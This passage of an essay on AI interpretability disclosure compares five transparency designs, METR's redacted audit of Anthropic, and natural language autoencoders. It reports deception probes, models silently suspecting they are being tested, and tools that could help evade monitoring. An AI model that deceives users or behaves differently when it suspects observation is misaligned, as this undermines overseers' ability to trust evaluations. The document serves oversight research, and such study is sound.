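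Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that benchmark scores mean much to investors or policymakers. Feature labels would surely mean less. The full catalogue matters mainly to people who can experiment on the model, and labels and examples alone are least adequate for those people.

### Five designs

| Design | What it reveals | What it proves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public catalogue at level 2 | Every feature the developer chose to list | Very little without the model | Private or copyrighted text in the examples; false reassurance from failed searches |
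| Public list of prespecified safety concepts, with test results | How well the developer can detect each concept, and whether it affects behaviour | As much as the tests do, if someone else repeats them | Developers may train against the listed concepts |
| Hosted tool that answers queries | Which features respond to text the reader chooses | That labels hold up on new text, if the developer runs the tool honestly | Could help people copy the model or evade monitoring |
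| Full access for approved auditors, with a public summary | The auditor's conclusions | A good deal to the auditor, less to everyone else | Redactions, and auditors who depend on the developer |
| Report on how interpretability affected the release decision | Which tools the developer used, what it found and what it did about it | Only that the developer has made the statement | The developer can leave out inconvenient findings |

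The second design gives up the main advantage of an inventory, which is that nobody has to decide beforehand which risks to look for. But it gives readers numbers they can use. Each row could state how the developer tested for the concept, how often the test detected it, how often the test raised a false alarm and how suppressing the concept affected the model's behaviour.

For deception, Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a detector performs like the weakest of these in real use, and a model deceives its user in one conversation in 1,000. Out of a million conversations, the detector would flag 950 deceptive ones and about 9,990 honest ones, so it would be right about

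950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

of the time. It would also miss 50 deceptive conversations. A customer could work out from this how many people it would need to review the flags.

A recent model card for a much simpler system shows why such numbers are useful. In November 2026, OpenAI published test results for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for other racial groups. Organisations that use the classifier can respond by changing its threshold, adding human review or pressing OpenAI to find the cause. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, co-wrote the article.

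A general-purpose model has no single task to score, so its developer would first need an agreed list of concepts. Someone other than the developer should choose the concepts before the model is finished, and every company should test the same ones. Readers would then notice a blank row for deception in a list of 50 concepts, but not a missing entry among 34 million. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the first company to publish candid results can attract criticism or even liability. Competitors that publish nothing may have the same faults or worse.

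A hosted tool would let readers try their own text instead of relying on the developer's examples. It would also be harder to fake than a page of examples, because its answers would have to remain consistent across thousands of unexpected queries. But the tool could help people copy a closed model, so it would suit approved researchers better than the general public.

A report on the release decision takes the least work to produce of the five designs and reveals the least to competitors. It would be most useful if the developer had to name the findings that changed the model or delayed its release, and describe a finding that would have stopped the release. Regulators could use it directly, and journalists could compare it with what the company did later. On its own, though, it is another self-report by the developer.

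The first design better preserves the chance of an unexpected discovery, but only for readers who can follow up what they find. For closed models, auditors could have that chance without a public catalogue. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a similar idea from the evaluator METR, in which some information would go only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that disclosure rules can encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. That would be a particular danger with interpretability, because a developer could avoid having to explain awkward features by not training a dictionary.

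### What the public gets when only an auditor sees the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of the fourth design, although it concerned the speed of AI research and not a model's features. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and that a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

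In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

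The public still learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

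An auditor could check a developer's published inventory against its internal notes. If the developer labeled a feature "customer service explanations" in the inventory and "lying to customers" in the notes, the auditor could report the difference.

But outsiders cannot easily check the auditor's work. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

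The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine them. A summary is enough when the evidence allows only one conclusion, but when experts could reasonably disagree, readers need to see the evidence or at least have a second auditor see it. Evidence from features is usually ambiguous. For example, the feature for "unsafe and risky code" in Claude Mythos Preview could either encourage bad behaviour or stop it.

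Outside assessments don't always need heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where explicitly noted, none of the companies withheld additional information that was important to the report's conclusions. The amount of redaction may depend on the subject, since the causes of fast progress are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A feature dictionary is less sensitive, so an audit of one might need fewer redactions, except where the examples come from training tasks.

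An agreement with auditors could require the developer to give a reason for each redaction and to let a second approved auditor see the same material. It could also exempt certain facts from redaction, such as the number of safety-related features tested and the share that failed.

### Putting activations into words

By 2026, developers were also using a tool that does without a list of features. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training reduces

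‖h − ĥ‖²,

the same squared error as in a sparse autoencoder. The difference is that the information now has to pass through ordinary language instead of a list of feature strengths.

The reconstructor learns by comparing its result with the original. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. At first the verbalizer produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training they explained 60–80%. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style, because training on reconstruction error alone doesn't ensure that the descriptions stay readable.

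In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, descriptions of the model's activations already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two to the model's real activation, the model switched to a new rhyme about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house". The description had captured something that affected the model's choice, but it also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text.

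The tool helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Anthropic also used the descriptions to estimate how often Claude suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

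Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that invented details usually fit the text's theme. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers read for repeated themes and check important findings by other means.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

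*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training method tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether it is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "white jacket" whenever the model was reading a comic poem. The reconstructor could learn that these words mean a comic poem and rebuild the activation well, even though there was no jacket. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the same point about added claims. If two versions of a claim lead to the same reconstruction, training does not favor the true one.

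More training may make this worse. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Chen's remedy is to consider all the activations a description could refer to and score it by the probability it gives the real one. Suppose an activation is a single number, 1. One description fits the activations −1 and 1 equally well, and another fits −2 and 2. The best single guess from either description is 0, so both get a squared error of 1, although only the first fits the real activation. A score based on probability would give the first description 50% and the second zero. A method of this kind kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details on three families of open models.

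Šekrst and Geld also question the figures for test awareness. Rewriting a test to look more realistic lowers the measured suspicion, but it would also do so if the activation only responded to prompts that looked artificial or were formatted like a benchmark. They worry that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" will treat a description as testimony, or the lack of one as exoneration. That objection applies to feature labels too, but readers will find a fluent sentence easier to believe than a label such as "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres".

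Their criticism applies most strongly to a single description that nobody has checked. In the case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up the descriptions with other evidence, such as the faulty training examples. An outside reader of a system card usually can't check a description against such evidence.

### Do such tools make a fixed catalogue obsolete?

For a company investigating its own model, sentences describing activations can partly replace a feature dictionary. A dictionary can express an activation only as a sum of the features it contains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that its coverage has unpredictable gaps. A sentence can name New York City even if the dictionary has only "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

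The newer tool has a serious disadvantage as a form of disclosure, because publishing it for a closed model would give away something very close to the model itself. The verbalizer is a complete, modified copy of the model, and the reconstructor is a copy of its earlier layers. A dictionary's weights reveal far less. The developer could instead host the tool, as Neuronpedia does for several open models, or publish selected descriptions, though with selected descriptions readers would again depend on the developer's choice of examples.

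The descriptions are also harder to audit. An auditor who runs the same encoder on the same activation gets the same feature values, apart from tiny rounding differences. The verbalizer generates text partly at random, so two runs can produce different claims. It also doesn't produce a list that readers can browse or compare with last year's.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published a month after the paper on natural language autoencoders, includes new work on sparse autoencoders, so Anthropic has not abandoned dictionaries. An auditor could sensibly search thousands of transcripts using features, which take little compute, then use descriptions to form an idea of what is happening in the few that stand out, and run experiments to test that idea. A disclosure rule that specified the questions to answer, instead of the tool, would allow all three methods.

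### Where the main participants stand

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose such problems within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful AI would arrive first. He still opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, which is the fifth design. He hoped this disclosure would make companies compete to be more responsible.

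Amodei also gave a reason to doubt the first design. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, a catalogue of 30 million would cover at most about 3% of them. In the same essay, he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, so his company stands to gain from attention to the field.

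By 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he explains that he had favoured disclosure while the shape of the risks was unclear, and that they had since become clear enough for binding rules. He now wanted technical testing and audits, as for aircraft, with the power to block a release. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, despite the hundreds of pages in Anthropic's model cards and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Neither a longer document nor a feature inventory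 edited by the developer would solve that problem.

Google DeepMind's researchers have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Seth and Sankarapu describe this as a shift to pragmatic interpretability and link it to findings that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple probes on practical tasks. On this view, a method deserves effort if it solves a problem better than simpler alternatives. By that standard, a tested detector for one dangerous behaviour is easier to justify than a complete catalogue of a model's features. DeepMind has nevertheless published the largest set of feature dictionaries for outside researchers.

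Lan and colleagues think the field needs shared standards before outsiders can rely on its findings. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and where experts would gradually turn good practice into guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others, so that if a later study showed a popular labelling test was flawed, readers could find every claim that relied on it. They base the proposal partly on biology, where a standard called MIAME sets out the minimum that researchers must report about certain genetic experiments. The proposal contains no finished standard for inventories, and they advise against trusting any audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

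Seth and Sankarapu would rather have developers extend auditors' access than publish more documents. They would add internal evidence, such as probes, to what evaluators already get under voluntary agreements. In the near term, they prefer this to new legal mandates because interpretability is not yet mature enough to settle claims about hidden objectives on its own. People who trust behavioural tests more can point to the auditing experiments in which varied prompts exposed more hidden flaws than dictionary features did.

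None of these people or groups asks for a mandatory feature inventory, and there appears to be no formal proposal for one. The closest is Amodei's 2025 request that companies disclose how they use interpretability, which they could do without publishing any features.
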